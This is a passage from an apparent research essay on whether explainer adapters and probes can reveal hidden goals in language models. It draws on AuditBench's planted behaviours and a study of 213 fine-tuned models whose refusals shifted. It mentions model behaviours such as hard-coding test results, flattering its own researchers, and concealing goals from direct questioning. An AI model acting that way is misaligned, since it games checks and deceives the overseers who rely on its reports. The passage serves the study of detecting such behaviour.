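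After success in such a test, an auditor would no longer have to assume that accuracy carries over from city names to goals, but would still have to assume that it carries over from planted goals to goals that arise in ordinary training. The same bound applies, with planted goals in place of benign features. Its λ now includes the error rate on goals that arise in ordinary training, for which nobody has the right answers.

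Planted goals may be easier to read than goals that emerge in ordinary training. In AuditBench, the behaviours belong to a fictitious model called PRISM-4, and the system prompt identifies the target as PRISM-4. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that narrow fine-tuning of this kind changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations, whereas behaviours that emerge in ordinary training may be spread more widely. Researchers also usually train the explainer on a version of the model without the planted goal, so the goal stands out as a change.

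Shenoy and colleagues tested the importance of that last point with two AuditBench behaviours. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and the other is the one that hard-codes test results. When the team added the behaviour after training the adapter, the adapter reported it 22 and 26 percent of the time. When the model used to train the adapter already had the behaviour, the rates fell to 8 and 10 percent. Even 8 percent is informative, because direct questioning had never revealed the behaviour in either model. But the drop is consistent with explainers partly learning to ignore whatever is always there.

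*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) comes closest so far to testing unplanted targets. Yoshida and colleagues downloaded 213 fine-tuned models from the public website Hugging Face, most of which had been trained for their makers' own purposes. Fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals as a side effect. To check for this, they gave each model 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories and compared its compliance with the original model's. They then trained adapters to state whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category, and by how much.

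When both the models and the categories were new, the best adapter scored 41.3 on an average of several accuracy measures, compared with 35.3 for a standard adapter and 33.7 for always guessing the most common answer. Most of the improvement came from Qwen3-14B. On Gemma3-12B, the best adapter gave the right direction 51.9 percent of the time, compared with 51.0 percent for always guessing the most common answer. Some transfer to unplanted changes therefore seems possible, but the evidence is weak, and only about a tenth of the 213 models were in the test set.

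Yoshida and colleagues also trained probes on the same models' activations, so theirs is one of the few studies that compare what can be decoded with what is reported for unplanted changes. The probes scored 36.8 on new models and new categories, below the best adapter, but slightly outscored it on familiar models and new categories, 54.1 to 52.3. There is no clear sign that the reports left out information the probes could decode. But these models had no known reason to hide that they refuse less often, and a weaker tendency to refuse is quite different from a goal.

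Researchers could measure the same explainer's accuracy on a series of cases between planted secrets and natural goals: goals planted through documents, goals planted through rewards, side effects of fine-tuning, and dispositions such as sycophancy that commercial models acquire without anyone intending it. If accuracy stayed level along the series, the inference to natural goals would be more credible. A steady decline would suggest that accuracy on natural goals is lower still. The results of Szablewski and colleagues on harmless quirks point towards a decline.

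The correct labels for side effects and sycophancy come from observing the model's behaviour. A goal that has not yet affected a model's behaviour can't be labelled this way, so it can't be included in the series.
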